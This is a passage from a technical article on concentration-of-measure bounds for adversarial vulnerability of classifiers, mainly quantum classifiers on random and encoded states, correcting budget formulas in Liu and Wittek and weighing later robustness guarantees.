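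Even if tokens were independent, changing √n of them would change the meaning considerably. In a film review of 1,000 tokens, a budget of 96 changes could rewrite about five sentences, including the verdict. The theorem guarantees a misclassified review within that distance, but that review's true label may differ from the original's. A single word, such as "not", can often reverse the label. The theorem therefore does not show that an adversary can fool a classifier while preserving the meaning.

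Hamming distance can also be large for a trivial change. Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts all the others and can change the word at nearly every position. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements, avoids this problem. It is never larger than Hamming distance, so any concentration bound for Hamming distance also holds for edit distance. But a paraphrase can be far from the original in both distances.

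### Uniformly random quantum states

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has two basis states. A system of q qubits has one basis state for each string of q bits, and its state assigns a complex number to each basis state. These numbers form a unit vector with d = 2^q entries, so d is 1,024 for 10 qubits and about a billion for 30. A typical quantum classifier applies a trained circuit to the state and measures one or more qubits, with outcomes of +1 or −1. It repeats this on identical copies of the state, averages the outcomes to get y, and uses the sign of y as the label.

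Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, generate a uniformly random state by applying a random matrix from SU(d) to a fixed state. SU(d) is the group of d × d complex matrices that preserve length and have determinant 1. The matrix is drawn from the Haar distribution, the only probability distribution on SU(d) that stays the same under multiplication by any fixed matrix in the group.

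With the Hilbert–Schmidt distance, these groups form a normal Lévy family with k1 = √2 and k2 = 1/4. The value of k2 follows from Gromov's curvature bound, because SU(d) has Ricci curvature d/2. The budget that Liu and Wittek print has the same slip as the printed version of the general theorem. Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, give the correct form:

(2/√d)·[√ln(√2/ε) + √ln(√2/γ)].

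Raising the risk from 1% to 99% therefore takes a budget of 8.90/√d. This budget is a distance between matrices, but moving the matrix by b moves the state by at most b, so it is also enough for states. A random state is a uniform point on the unit sphere in 2d real dimensions, and using the constants for the sphere reduces the budget to 4.29/√(d − 1). This smaller budget is 9.5% of the typical distance between two states for 10 qubits, 0.3% for 20 and 0.009% for 30.

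Liu and Wittek conclude that the budget for states shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/d. The 1/d comes from a stray factor of d in their conversion from matrices to states, an error that Liao and colleagues repeat. A simple classifier shows that 1/d is too small. Suppose y is the average outcome of measuring one qubit, and the classifier is wrong on the 1% of states with the largest y. For random states, y has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Changing a state by b in trace norm, a standard distance between quantum states that ranges from 0 to 2, changes y by at most b. The adversary therefore needs a trace-norm budget of at least about 4.65/√d to reach a risk of 99%. For 10 qubits, the published formula gives a budget of only 0.012, which raises this classifier's risk to at most 2.7%.

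Liu and Wittek also consider a user who has someone else prepare the state and then tests whether it is the right one. In their calculation, the correction lowers the minimum number of copies needed to detect changes as small as the budget from about d⁴ to about d². This is still exponential in the number of qubits, about 10¹² copies for 20 qubits, so their main conclusion holds.

Random states are hard to classify even without an adversary. Since y is typically about 1/√d, finding its sign takes about d measurements, or about a billion for 30 qubits. *Practical insights into controlling exponential concentration in quantum machine learning* (2026) lists strong entanglement and measurements across all the qubits among the causes of this effect, and treats them as limits on which quantum models people can train.

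### Are practical states random?

Liao and colleagues object that nobody needs to classify uniformly random states. A practical classifier might receive images, with each pixel value u encoded in its own qubit as cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two basis states. These encoded images have total probability zero under the uniform distribution, so a classifier could fail on all of them without affecting its ordinary error. A bound for random states therefore gives no information about images.

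Most states may not be physically reachable. *Quantum simulation of time-dependent Hamiltonians and the convenient illusion of Hilbert space* (2011) proves that a system with local interactions can reach only an exponentially small volume of Hilbert space in polynomial time. As with localized images, a small volume does not by itself rule out concentration, which depends on how probability is spread over the reachable states.

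For example, suppose a classifier measures only the first of 30 qubits. If the whole state is uniformly random, a trace-norm change of about 0.00014 can alter the prediction on 99% of inputs. If each qubit is instead in an independent random state, y is uniform between −1 and 1, and a change of 0.1 can alter the prediction on at most 10% of inputs, however many qubits are added. The dimension d is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the distribution.

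Liao and colleagues derive a revised bound for images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian noise. If no label covers more than half the inputs, the adversary can change the prediction on at least a fraction 1 − γ of them. A budget equal to the greatest distance the encoded state can move when the latent vector moves by √ln(π/(2γ²)) is enough. For γ = 1%, the latent vector moves by 3.1.

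They conclude that this budget falls only like 1/√q, not exponentially, as the number of qubits q grows. If a latent move of 3.1 changes the pixel values by a total of 1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, the state moves by about 0.11 in trace norm. For uniformly random states of 784 qubits, the budget would be about 10⁻¹¹⁷.

The 1/√q rate comes from the encoding, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, not from concentration. It assumes that the total change in pixel values stays fixed as pixels are added. If every pixel changes by 0.1 instead, the two encoded images are almost perfectly distinguishable, with a trace norm close to 2, and the bound is useless. In either case, the result is an upper bound on robustness, so it removes the evidence for extreme vulnerability but does not show that any classifier is robust.

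Dowling, West and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, give a guarantee in the other direction. A change of size b in trace norm alters y by at most b, so no change smaller than |y| can alter the prediction. Training pushes y away from zero on the training data, and with enough examples it should do the same on new data from the same source. The change needed to alter a prediction then need not shrink as the number of qubits grows. However, this argument bounds only the average margin, and an average margin of 1/2 in favour of the correct label guarantees a margin of at least 1/4 on only a third of inputs.

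If a classifier separates inputs with large margins in this way, the inputs cannot be concentrated at that scale, for the same reason that images with well-separated classes cannot be.

The encoding also matters if the adversary can alter only the classical data. Dowling and colleagues calculate that changing each of N values by a small amount δ moves the state by about √N·δ when each value has its own qubit, but by only about δ under amplitude encoding, which uses the values as the entries of the state vector. Some of the exponential vulnerability is also only apparent under amplitude encoding. An image with 3,072 values fits into 12 qubits, so d is 4,096, and a budget of order 1/√d is no smaller than the usual budget for classical data with that many coordinates.

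Later work has not settled the cause of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) still assumes uniformly random inputs in one theorem, but calls this a simplification that may give pessimistic results. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) describes why quantum models are vulnerable as an open question, with concentration of measure as one possible answer. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) avoids assumptions about the input distribution by giving upper and lower bounds on the distance from each state to the nearest one with a different prediction.
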